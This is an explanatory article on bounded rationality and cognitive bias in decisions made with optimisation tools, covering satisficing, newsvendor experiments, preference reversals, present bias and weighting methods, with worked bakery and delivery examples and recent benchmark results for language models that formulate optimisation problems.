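# Bounded rationality and cognitive bias in decisions made with AI optimisation tools

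## Optimisation tools, bounded rationality and the points where people enter the decision

An optimisation tool is software that recommends the action scoring best on a stated objective within stated constraints. Airlines use such tools to roster crews, and delivery firms use them to route vans. The mathematics comes mostly from operations research, a discipline that took shape in military logistics during the Second World War. People state what counts as best, supply some of the figures, and usually decide whether to act on the recommendation. They do this with limited time, information, attention and computing ability, a condition that economists and psychologists call bounded rationality. They are also prone to cognitive biases, which are systematic, predictable departures of judgement or choice from a stated standard.

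### An optimisation problem in a bakery

Suppose a baker decides each morning how many trays of bread and how many trays of pastries to make. Either kind of tray takes half an hour in the oven, and the oven is free for six hours. A tray of bread needs 15 minutes of work by hand and a tray of pastries needs 45, and the baker has six hours for that too. Bread brings in £20 profit a tray and pastries £30. With $x$ trays of bread and $y$ trays of pastries, the problem is:

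$$\text{maximise } 20x + 30y$$

$$\text{subject to } x + y \le 12 \text{ (oven)}, \quad x + 3y \le 24 \text{ (quarter-hours of hand work)},$$

with $x$ and $y$ whole numbers no smaller than zero.

The decision variables are $x$ and $y$, the things the baker can choose. The objective is the quantity the tool maximises (or, in other problems, minimises), here the day's profit. The constraints rule out plans the bakery could not carry out, and a plan that satisfies all of them is called feasible. Baking only bread (twelve trays) brings in £240, as does baking only pastries (eight trays). The best feasible plan is six trays of each, which brings in £300.

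Software that forecasts how many pastries customers will buy makes a prediction, which the baker can check against the till at closing time. "Bake six trays" is a recommendation. It depends on the forecast, the constraints and what the baker wants, so two bakers with the same perfect forecast could rightly bake different amounts.

### What the tools are in late 2026

The most established tools are solvers, such as the commercial program Gurobi, which take a problem already in mathematical form and search for the best feasible plan. Some newer tools are learned policies, which are trained models that map a situation to an action without setting up a new problem each time. The largest recent change is that language models now do much of the work before solving, which is to turn a description in ordinary language into variables, an objective and constraints. This step "often still requires human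 experts", according to *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026).

*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes a solver program, a Python environment runs it, and the model reads the result or error message. The model then repairs an index or changes a constraint and runs the program again. A second version of the system also keeps an editable record of the problem's sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. On nine benchmarks totalling 2,634 problems, a small open model (Qwen3.5-9B) averaged 46% correct with a single attempt, 65% with the loop and 68% with the record added.

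Unlike real clients, those benchmarks supply a self-contained problem. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total, kept the gaps in the clients' original material, and gave each language model a simulated client to question. When the eleven models delivered a workable plan, its quality averaged between 97% and 101% of the human experts' solution, though each model's average covers only the tasks it managed, which may have been the easier ones. The main difficulty was delivering a workable plan. The most reliable model in the main comparison, Grok 4.6, satisfied every hard constraint in 88% of its attempts, and no model matched the experts when failed deliveries were scored as zero.

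Language models can also design the solving algorithm, which *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) treats as a separate use from translating the problem. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this use on 180 problems from the research literature, with up to ten million variables and constraints. On 39% of the large instances, the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, wrote programs that came within 1% of Gurobi's result or beat it, in no more time. The test allowed one program per problem and a few rounds of fixing execution errors, so it probably understates what an agent with more time to experiment could do. Gurobi itself does not reach optimality within an hour on 46% of the large instances, so much of what practitioners call optimisation at this scale ends with the best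 answer found before time runs out.

### Simon: search until good enough

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, had long before built a theory of choice around limits of this sort. Economic theory at the time assumed that people know their options clearly, have stable preferences and can compute the best course. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that this would require them to attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcome each option leads to, or at least the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

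In Simon's replacement model, a person considers only some of the available options and judges each outcome as either satisfactory or not. The person takes the first option found whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon named this way of choosing satisficing. His example is a house sale in which offers arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

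Simon derived the optimal acceptance price for the house in an appendix. On any given day, it equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on. But to compute it, the seller needs the probability distribution of offers for every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

The same idea applies to the bakery. Simon pointed out that in linear programming (optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, like the baker's), one can replace the goal of maximising profit with another constraint, such as $20x + 30y \ge 270$. Eight trays of bread and four of pastries make a profit of £280, so the search can stop there, £20 short of the optimum. Thresholds also help when a person has several aims and no common unit for them. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige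 can set a minimum for each without working out how much salary a better climate is worth.

Simon's companion paper of 1956 shifted the focus from the decision-maker to the environment. It models an animal searching for food, and the results depend on the environment as well as on the animal. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a later computer version, shows how much vision and fairly direct movement matter where food is rare. A simple rule that does well in one environment may do badly in another, a point that Simon's successors made central to their work.

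Many economists accepted these limits but still modelled decisions as optimisation. In 1961 George Stigler treated search as a cost, so a rational buyer keeps looking at used cars until one more visit would cost more than it is likely to save. Simon objected that this buyer must now estimate the marginal costs and returns of searching, in a situation that was already too complicated to optimise. The objection seems right about how people decide, but it applies less to software, which can often measure how much another minute of computing has improved the result.

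In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon argued that a decision tool has to run on the data and computers available. Its builders can either simplify the world until they can compute an optimum, or keep more of the world's detail and accept a satisfactory answer. Neither approach is better in general. Simon had taken the first in a study of factory planning, where he and his co-authors assumed that all the costs were quadratic. This reduced a very hard problem to a linear rule that needed only the expected level of sales. The rule was optimal for a factory with quadratic costs, but at best satisfactory for a real one. The same caution applies to every recommendation an optimisation tool makes, because "optimal" describes only how the recommendation performs in the model.

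### Kahneman and Tversky: predictable error

Simon had described how people cope with their limits. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied where coping goes wrong, and found that many errors lean in a consistent direction. In their view people replace hard judgements with easier ones, using rules of thumb called heuristics, which mostly work and sometimes mislead. Four of the biases in this tradition matter most for decisions made with optimisation tools:

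- Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant.
- Framing is a change in choice that comes from describing the same options differently.
- Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.
- Status quo bias is a preference for the current option or habit because it is current.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated loss aversion by calculating that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites a 2024 meta-analysis with a lower mean, 1.97, and a median of 1.69. It also describes experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which participants showed no loss aversion, including some with repeated choices and some with small stakes. Many decisions made with optimisation tools are small and repeated, so a designer shouldn't assume that the laboratory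 ratio applies to them.

A bias needs a standard to depart from, and the standard is often open to argument. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at about 80%. Bayes' rule, which combines the witness's accuracy with the share of Blue cabs, gives

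$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.41.$$

Kahneman and Tversky concluded from a problem involving witness testimony that people neglect base rates. Critics replied that the right answer depends on a theory of how witnesses testify, which the problem leaves out.

### Gigerenzer: when a simple rule beats the optimum

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues objected more generally that Kahneman and Tversky's programme counts every bias as an error, when some biases help. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe rationality as a fit between the structures of the mind and those of the environment, and call the study of that fit ecological rationality.

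Their case rests partly on statistics, where "bias" has another meaning. When a model makes predictions from a sample of data, its average squared error splits into parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, across many possible samples. Variance is how much they would change from one sample to the next, and noise is the error that no model can remove. A model that forecasts pastry sales from two weeks of receipts, with terms for weather, weekday and school holidays, can fit those two weeks almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the third, because it has fitted chance variation in the data. A plain average ignores real influences, so it has more bias, but it barely changes with the sample. With little data, the plain average can therefore be more accurate. An optimiser using the more complex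 model's forecast would then correctly compute the best plan for the wrong level of sales.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports comparisons across many data sets in which two very simple rules predicted new cases better than linear regression, especially when the samples were small. One rule, tallying, gives every cue the same weight. The other, take-the-best, goes through the cues in order of importance and decides on the first that separates the options. Because these comparisons tested prediction, they apply more directly to a tool's inputs than to its search for a plan. No single simple rule of this kind did well on all the common benchmark data sets, although almost every data set had a simple rule that worked well on it. A person therefore has to match the rule to the situation, and these results do not show that a given manager is using the right one.

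The dispute matters for judging an optimisation tool because it determines what counts as a mistake, although Kahneman and Tversky answered that it was merely about terminology. In laboratory stock-ordering experiments, the experimenter fixes the distribution of demand, so the computed optimum is a fair standard and the distance from it measures error. A shop has only an estimate of demand, so a departure from the tool's recommendation may be a bias or a correction, and the way to find out is to compare results.

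### The three points where people enter

People first enter the decision when they set the objective. In 1934–35 Simon studied public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept arguing over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure what a dollar of either achieved. One manager thought of a playground as green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children play with adult guidance. An optimisation tool would have needed a single objective, which the two managers did not have. One person can also lack a single objective. If the baker insists on at least nine trays of bread so that regular customers can find it late in the day, the best plan becomes nine trays of bread and three of pastries, and profit falls from £300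 to £270. The tool can compute the £30 loss, but the baker has to decide whether the extra bread is worth it, and may decide differently on different days.

People can also enter the decision through its inputs. The plan for six trays of pastries assumes that all six will sell, and a person or a forecasting program supplied that assumption. A baker who guesses at demand may anchor on yesterday's sales. When a language model writes the problem, it also depends on facts that only the client has. In the *OR-License* tests, the simulated client gave further facts only when asked, and at most three per question, so the model had to notice what was missing. Wang and colleagues classified badly mapped data and badly formulated objectives as separate types of model error. After either error, a solver can correctly solve a problem that differs from the client's.

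Finally, people accept or change the output. Software that informs or recommends while a person keeps the final decision is a decision support system, and a decision that differs from its recommendation is an override. Some overrides come from algorithm aversion, which means relying less on an algorithm than on a person even when the algorithm performs better. The opposite failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Overrides can also come from private information, which is relevant information that a person has but that is missing from the tool. Suppose the baker overrides "six and six" by making eight trays of bread and four of pastries. If the school next door is closed and only four trays of pastries will sell, the override earns £280, while the recommended plan would have earned at most £240. If demand is normal and the baker just dislikes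 the risk of leftover pastries, the same override earns £20 less than the recommended plan, but the record of trays baked is identical in both cases.

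## How people depart from the optimum when they decide alone

A fair test of unaided judgement needs a decision with an exact best answer, such as the newsvendor problem. In this problem, a seller can order stock only once, before knowing demand. A newsagent who orders too many papers throws the rest away, and one who orders too few loses sales. Fashion retailers ordering clothes months before the season and bakers deciding how many pastries to make face the same problem.

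### The best order

Suppose that each item costs $c$ and sells for $p$, and that unsold items are worthless. A seller who already plans to order $q$ items is considering one more. The extra item costs $c$ whatever happens, but it brings in $p$ only if demand is above $q$. If $F(q)$ is the chance of demand being at or below $q$, the extra item is worth buying as long as

$$p\,(1 - F(q)) > c.$$

The larger the order, the smaller the chance of selling one more item. The seller should keep adding items until the two sides are equal, which happens at the order $q^*$ for which

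$$F(q^*) = \frac{p - c}{p}.$$

So the chance of demand being at or below the order should equal the profit on each sale as a share of the price.

Take a price of 12 francs and demand that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, so that $F(q) = q/300$. At a cost of 3 francs the ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75. Average demand is 150 in both cases. An order of $q$ leaves $q^2/600$ items unsold on average, so the expected profit is

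$$12\left(q - \frac{q^2}{600}\right) - cq = (12 - c)\,q - 0.02\,q^2.$$

The table compares the best orders with orders of 180 and 135, which are close to what people choose in experiments.

| Cost per item | Best order | Expected profit | Typical order | Expected profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 1,012.5 | 180 | 972 | 40.5 (4%) |
| 9 | 75 | 112.5 | 135 | 40.5 | 72 (64%) |

The percentages are far apart even though the two profit curves have the same curvature. At either cost, missing the best order by $m$ items loses $0.02m^2$ francs. A miss of 60 would therefore lose 72 francs at the lower cost too, but that is only 7% of a profit of 1,012.5 francs. Because the loss grows with the square of the miss, a small miss loses very little, such as 2 francs for a miss of 10 items.

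The cost of a bias therefore depends on how flat the objective is near its peak and how much profit there is to lose. For a small miss $m$, the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p f(q^*)\,m^2$, where $f(q^*)$ is the density of demand around the best order. A high price $p$ or tightly bunched demand makes the peak sharper. Khanra and Soman (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Newsboy Model*, derive the exact formula and find the problem much more sensitive to a wrong order than the economic order quantity model, a standard formula for how much to reorder when demand is steady. They also show that when demand follows a bell curve, ordering too much costs more than ordering too little by the same amount on low-margin goods, and less on high-margin goods. In experiments, people tend to make the more expensive error in both cases.

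### What people order

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave this problem to 34 MBA students at Duke University. The students sold imaginary "wodgets" at 12 francs each for 30 rounds. Each wodget cost them 3 francs in 15 of the rounds and 9 francs in the other 15. They knew that demand was uniform from 1 to 300, and before ordering they could look up the spread of profits for any quantity. After each round they saw the actual demand and their own profit. The experimenters paid one student, picked at random, according to the profit earned.

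A computer error spoiled one student's data. The other 33 ordered an average of 176.68 units at the lower cost, where the best order was 225, and 134.06 at the higher cost, where it was 75. Schweitzer and Cachon estimated that this reduced expected profit by 5% at the lower cost and 61% at the higher cost. Researchers call this pattern the pull-to-centre effect, because average orders lie between average demand and the best order.

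In 2021, two teams repeated the experiment with the original instructions and almost the same sequence of demands. *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) reports the same pattern at both universities. The table also includes 20 students from Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment, who had studied the newsvendor problem in class the year before.

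| Participants | Average order at cost 3 (best: 225) | Average order at cost 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, 33 students | 176.7 | 134.1 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, 20 students taught the problem | 186.9 | 142.2 |
| Davis and Flicker, 40 students at Cornell | 196.3 | 131.3 |
| Davis and Flicker, 40 students at Texas–Dallas | 177.5 | 134.5 |

In all four groups the average order is further from the optimum at the higher cost. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found that the pull was very stable, but this difference between high-margin and low-margin goods varied a great deal. It depended on how likely losses were, how the experimenters presented the cost of running out, and whether participants had a decision support system. Their own experiment confirmed these influences.

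A group average can also hide what individuals do. In *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014) object that earlier claims about the effect rested only on group-level statistics. If a third of a group orders 225 and everyone else orders 150, the average is 175, though nobody ordered that amount. The students who had studied the problem may have been similarly split. At the lower cost, they moved a mean of 49% of the way from average demand to the best order, but the median was 67%. At the higher cost, the mean was 10% and the median was zero.

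### Explanations for the pull to the centre

Most of the obvious motives shift orders in the same direction whether the product's cost is high or low. Whatever the margin, sellers order too little if they dislike risk, hate waste or are loss averse in the simple sense of giving losses extra weight, and too much if they hate turning customers away. Schweitzer and Cachon's students ordered too little of the more profitable product and too much of the less profitable one. A mixture of motives could produce that, but only if the fear of running out were stronger for the less profitable product.

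Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, does better because it can produce errors in both directions when a round may end in either profit or loss. In this theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment removed the possibility of a loss for 24 of its students by raising the range of demand to between 901 and 1,200. Even a student who ordered 1,200 at the higher cost and sold only 901 would make 12 francs. With only gains possible, prospect theory predicts orders below the optimum at both costs. The students did order too little at the lower cost (1,093 against 1,125), but too much at the higher one (1,022 against 975). The test assumes that people measure gains and losses against their current wealth, however, and someone who had hoped for a profit of 3,000 francs might experience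 2,000 as a loss.

That left two explanations. One is anchoring, in which people start from average demand and adjust too little towards the best order. On average, the students moved 36% of the way at the lower cost and 21% at the higher one. The other is regret. People may dislike a gap between their order and actual demand, and so choose an order that keeps it small.

Average orders can't separate these two. Suppose that every item of mismatch, in either direction, feels like a loss of $k$ francs on top of the money. With uniform demand, the order that maximises profit minus regret is

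$$q = 150 + \frac{6}{6 + k}\,(q^* - 150).$$

This is also the formula for anchoring on 150 and adjusting by a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. With $k = 6$, the seller moves exactly halfway to the optimum. Matching the students' averages requires a $k$ of about 11 at the lower cost and 22 at the higher one, so neither explanation fits both averages with a single parameter value.

People might also regret their last order and move the next one towards the demand they just saw. Schweitzer and Cachon found some evidence of this. Students moved towards the previous demand in 25% of decisions and away from it in 11%, but repeated their order in the other 64%. Chasing demand also can't explain the first orders, which averaged 178 and 140 before anyone had seen any demand. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* offers a fuller learning model, in which people give extra weight to recent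 rounds and to the profits of orders they placed. Its predictions follow the observed patterns, and the pull towards the centre remained when the experimenters doubled the payoffs or had people order less often.

*Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game* also starts from hindsight. After a round with leftovers, a seller feels an impulse to order less, and after a sell-out an impulse to order more. In a simple version, each impulse is as strong as the profit missed, and the order settles where the two are equal on average. For the example, that means solving

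$$(12 - c)(300 - q)^2 = c\,q^2,$$

which gives 190 at the lower cost and 110 at the higher one. Both lie between average demand and the optimum, and the calculation needs no figure fitted to anyone's behaviour.

Su (2008), in *Bounded Rationality in Newsvendor Models*, showed that a person might have no leaning towards the centre at all. In Su's model people choose better orders more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The probability of choosing an order follows the logit formula:

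$$P(q) = \frac{e^{\Pi(q)/\beta}}{\int_0^{300} e^{\Pi(x)/\beta}\,dx},$$

where $\Pi(q)$ is the expected profit and $\beta$ measures how noisy the choice is. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best order. When it is very large, every order is about equally likely and the average is 150. In between, the choices form a bell curve centred on the best order but cut off at 0 and 300. With a best order of 225 there are 225 units of room for error below and only 75 above, so random errors pull the average down. With a best order of 75 they pull it up.

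With $\beta$ at about 680, the formula gives an average order of 177 at the lower cost, almost exactly the average Schweitzer and Cachon observed. But it also predicts that nearly a third of orders at that cost would be above 225, and at most three of the 33 students ordered that much in their first round at that cost. At the higher cost, it predicts that nearly a third would be below 75, but only one student's first order was. Fresh random errors in every round are also hard to reconcile with students repeating their last order 64% of the time.

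Kremer, Minner and Van Wassenhove (2010) ran a more direct test in *Do Random Errors Explain Newsvendor Behavior?*, changing the wording but keeping the payoffs. Both sets of instructions used the same table of seven options and seven equally likely outcomes. One described the options as order quantities from 100 to 700 and the outcomes as levels of demand, and the other described the options as lotteries labelled A to G. The wording affected people's choices, which Su's formula cannot explain because it contains only payoffs. Kremer and colleagues concluded that people use strategies tied to demand, such as anchoring on its average, chasing it or trying to match it.

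Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) turned the newsvendor problem into a mathematically identical game about price gouging and found an equivalent pattern, which they attribute to the structure of the task rather than to anything about stock. This seems to conflict with the lottery result, but the two are compatible if the pattern depends on having an uncertain number to aim at, because a seller setting a price may still have one and a person choosing between lotteries A and G does not. Random error probably contributes to the pattern but is unlikely to be the main cause.

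### Experience, feedback and training

The orders placed by Schweitzer and Cachon's students did not get closer to the optimum over 30 rounds. Davis and Flicker list earlier experiments in which the pull towards average demand persisted even when people played 100 rounds, chose from only three order quantities, saw the profit from every possible order, or placed standing orders that lasted ten rounds.

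Feedback is part of what makes the optimum hard to learn. At a cost of 3, an order of 180 earns more than the optimal 225 whenever demand is below about 191, which happens in 64% of rounds. The larger order still earns more on average, because it earns up to 405 francs more when demand is high and at most 135 francs less when demand is low. The difference varies so much between rounds that a person comparing the two orders would need about 140 rounds to distinguish the advantage of 225 from chance (at two standard errors). A baker who sees one outcome a day would need more than four months in which the distribution of demand did not change.

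People do learn when outcomes come fast enough. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports experiments in which participants set a stock level and could change it at any time while demand played out. They saw a new result every few seconds, and hundreds of results in all, according to the Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. The pull toward the center shrank substantially and perhaps disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the ordinary, slower version of the task. Seeing repeated results from the same order seems to have helped more than trying many different orders. Because demand in the laboratory followed one distribution throughout, this is good evidence for simulators as a training tool but weaker evidence that managers learn the same lesson at work.

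Professional experience helps less than one might expect. *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann, 2012) found broadly the same bias in experienced procurement managers as in students, and the managers made no better use of information or training. Managers with more education or a more senior post did better. In a 2008 working paper on the same comparison, Bolton and colleagues reported that managers' experience was most valuable when they knew only past demand. When everyone had the information needed to calculate the optimum, students who had taken operations courses did better than the managers.

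Classroom teaching alone is not reliable either. The 44 students in Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment had all had a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem the year before, but on average they still ordered too little at the lower cost and too much at the higher one. The 20 who faced the original range of demand did not order significantly different amounts from the students in the first experiment at either cost. Those who had taken the class may have forgotten the formula, or remembered it and preferred to order a different amount.

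Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Schweitzer and Cachon describe a 1996 study by Fisher and Raman, whose ordering algorithm increased a fashion manufacturer's profits by about 60% compared with its managers' unaided decisions. The managers had consistently ordered less than the algorithm recommended. Fashion usually has high margins, so the pull to the centre would explain this, but so would a dislike of risk.

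### Measuring unaided decisions before deployment

A firm that plans to install an ordering tool should first record what its buyers order without one. Once buyers see the tool's recommendation, it can anchor their orders, and the firm can no longer find out what they would have ordered on their own.

The record should separate bias from noise. Call the order minus the best order the miss. A buyer's bias is the average miss, and noise is the scatter of the misses around that average. (In the forecasting formula in the previous section, noise meant randomness in the outcome. Here it means inconsistency in the decisions.) In the worked example,

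$$\text{average loss} = 0.02 \times (\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the misses}).$$

Suppose the best order is 225. One buyer always orders 195, and another orders 195 half the time and 255 the other half. Each loses 18 francs a round on average. Adding 30 to every order eliminates the first buyer's loss but doubles the second buyer's average loss to 36 francs, because the second buyer now orders 225 half the time and 285 the other half.

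The firm should calculate the bias separately for high-margin and low-margin goods. Schweitzer and Cachon's students missed the optimum by −48 at one cost and +59 at the other. These average about +5, which looks like almost no bias. The firm should also keep each buyer's figures separate, because of the problem Lau and colleagues raise with group averages. If a buyer's orders have a standard deviation of 40, the firm needs about 16 of that buyer's decisions on comparable goods to estimate the bias to within 20 items either way.

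Noise is harder to measure on the job, because a buyer's orders may vary for good reasons. For example, a baker who makes fewer pastries when the school is closed is using private information. The firm can isolate the noise by giving a buyer the same written case twice, some weeks apart and mixed in with others, so that any difference between the answers is inconsistency. Past sales may also be well below what customers wanted if the shop sold out, so staff should note when each product ran out.

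A steady bias is easier to fix than noise because the firm can correct for it in advance. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Blair Flicker that turns managers' forecasts into debiased estimates of demand. Noise has no consistent direction to correct, but averaging the independent orders of two equally noisy buyers halves its variance.

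## Setting the tool's objective when preferences are inconsistent

In the newsvendor experiments everyone knew the objective, because the experimenters paid for profit. Most organisations want several things at once. A delivery firm may care about cost, speed and fairness between neighbourhoods, and its optimisation tool can only compare plans if someone says how much of one aim is worth how much of another. The usual form is a weighted sum. If a plan scores $s_1$ on cost, $s_2$ on speed and $s_3$ on fairness, with higher scores better, the tool maximises

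$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3.$$

The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the exchange rate between the two objectives. With weights of 0.6 on cost and 0.3 on speed, one point on cost is worth two points on speed. A manager may give different weights on different days, or when the question is worded differently, but the solver treats whichever weights it receives as exact.

Inconsistent preferences don't always affect the plan. In the bakery example, six trays each of bread and pastries is the best plan for any pastry profit between £20 and £60 a tray. Below £20 the baker should make only bread, and above £60 only pastries. Many changes in the weights therefore leave the plan unchanged, but a tiny change that crosses a threshold produces a very different one.

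### Choices and prices that disagree

The best-known evidence of unstable trade-offs comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

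The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. When they had chosen the safer bet, they asked a higher price for the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked a higher price for the safer one only 6% of the time. This pattern is called preference reversal. Indifference doesn't explain it, because students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as other students had rated theirs.

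Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting number. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

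The effect persisted even with real money and careful thought. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, had chosen the safer bet three times running, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reported the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

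The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with stronger incentives and stricter controls. They expected the reversals to disappear or shrink, but the reversals persisted, according to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017). Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments compared two ways of finding out what a bet is worth to someone. In one, people chose repeatedly between the bet and various sums of money, and the researchers inferred its value from those choices. These values mostly agreed with people's direct choices between bets. In the other, the same people stated the values themselves, and the reversals came back strongly.

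A tool's builder who asks a manager "How much would you pay to deliver a day sooner?" may get a different exchange rate between money and time from one who asks the same manager to choose between two delivery plans. Loomes and Pogrebna raise a similar worry about public policy, that a cost-benefit analysis built on stated prices could favour projects that citizens would not choose.

Wording can also shift trade-offs. In a framing problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. When another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A planner setting up a tool for emergency services could therefore give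 it a cautious or a risk-seeking objective, depending on whether the form is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

### Present bias

Preferences can also change simply because time passes. Present bias is giving extra weight to whatever happens now, over and above ordinary impatience. Economists usually write it as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta^k u_{t+k},$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit in period $t$, $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and $\beta$ is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. Without present bias, $\beta = 1$.

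Suppose the baker's oven needs a service, which costs £100 on one Friday or £120 on the next. Let $\delta = 0.99$ a week and $\beta = 0.7$. Four weeks before the first Friday, the early service feels like a cost of $0.7 \times 0.99^4 \times 100 = £67$ and the late one like $0.7 \times 0.99^5 \times 120 = £80$, so the baker tells the scheduling tool to book the early one. When that Friday arrives, the early service feels like the full £100 and the late one like only $0.7 \times 0.99 \times 120 = £83$, so the baker overrides the schedule and waits.

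With $\beta = 1$ this reversal could not happen, because the later service would feel 1.188 times as costly as the earlier one whatever the date. With present bias, the tool's recommendation depends on whether the baker states the objective a month ahead or on the day. Most people would side with the plan made a month ahead, but that is a judgement about which preference should count. The baker may also have a good reason to wait, such as being short of cash that week.

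### Weights from pairwise comparisons

A common way to find weights is to ask people to compare two aims at a time. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed this into a method called the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. Suppose a manager at the delivery firm says that cost is three times as important as speed, speed is three times as important as fairness, and cost is twice as important as fairness. The first two answers imply that cost is nine times as important as fairness, so the third contradicts them.

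| | Cost | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fairness | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each aim's weight is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. The roots are $\sqrt[3]{6} = 1.817$, $\sqrt[3]{1} = 1$ and $\sqrt[3]{1/6} = 0.550$, which give weights of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With three aims, Saaty's own calculation gives the same result. If the manager had said 9 instead of 2, the weights would have been 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

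The difference is enough to change the plan. Here are three delivery plans, scored from 0 to 100 on each aim:

| Plan | Cost | Speed | Fairness | Total with the answer 2 | Total with the answer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 0 | 60.4 | **71.5** |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 | **66.2** | 63.8 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 40 | 64.6 | 70.0 |

Saaty's consistency ratio measures how badly the answers conflict. It uses the table's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, which equals the number of aims $n$ when the answers agree perfectly and is larger when they don't. With three aims, $\lambda = 1 + r^{1/3} + r^{-1/3}$, where $r$ is the implied answer divided by the stated one. Here $r = 9/2$, so $\lambda = 3.257$. The ratio compares the excess with 0.58, Saaty's average for tables of this size filled in at random:

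$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{(\lambda - n)/(n-1)}{0.58} = \frac{0.257/2}{0.58} \approx 0.22.$$

The usual limit for the consistency ratio is 0.10, so the manager should reconsider the answers, but the ratio doesn't show which one to change. Raising the 2 to 9 would make them consistent. Or the manager could keep the 2 and decide that speed is only two-thirds as important as fairness, which would give fairness a weight of 0.27. The manager could also conclude that speed matters more than cost, which would give speed a weight of 0.50.

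The limit is only a convention. An answer of 4 would pass with a ratio of 0.06, even though consistency requires 9. The scale also causes trouble because it stops at 9. Someone who says that cost is 5 times as important as speed, and speed 5 times as important as fairness, would need to answer 25, and even an answer of 9 gives a ratio just over 0.10.

A more basic criticism is that "cost is 3 times as important as speed" has no clear meaning until the manager knows how much the plans differ on each. Cost deserves a large weight if the plans differ by £100,000 and a small one if they differ by £100. A manager who sets weights without knowing the differences can be consistent and still lead the tool to choose a plan they don't want.

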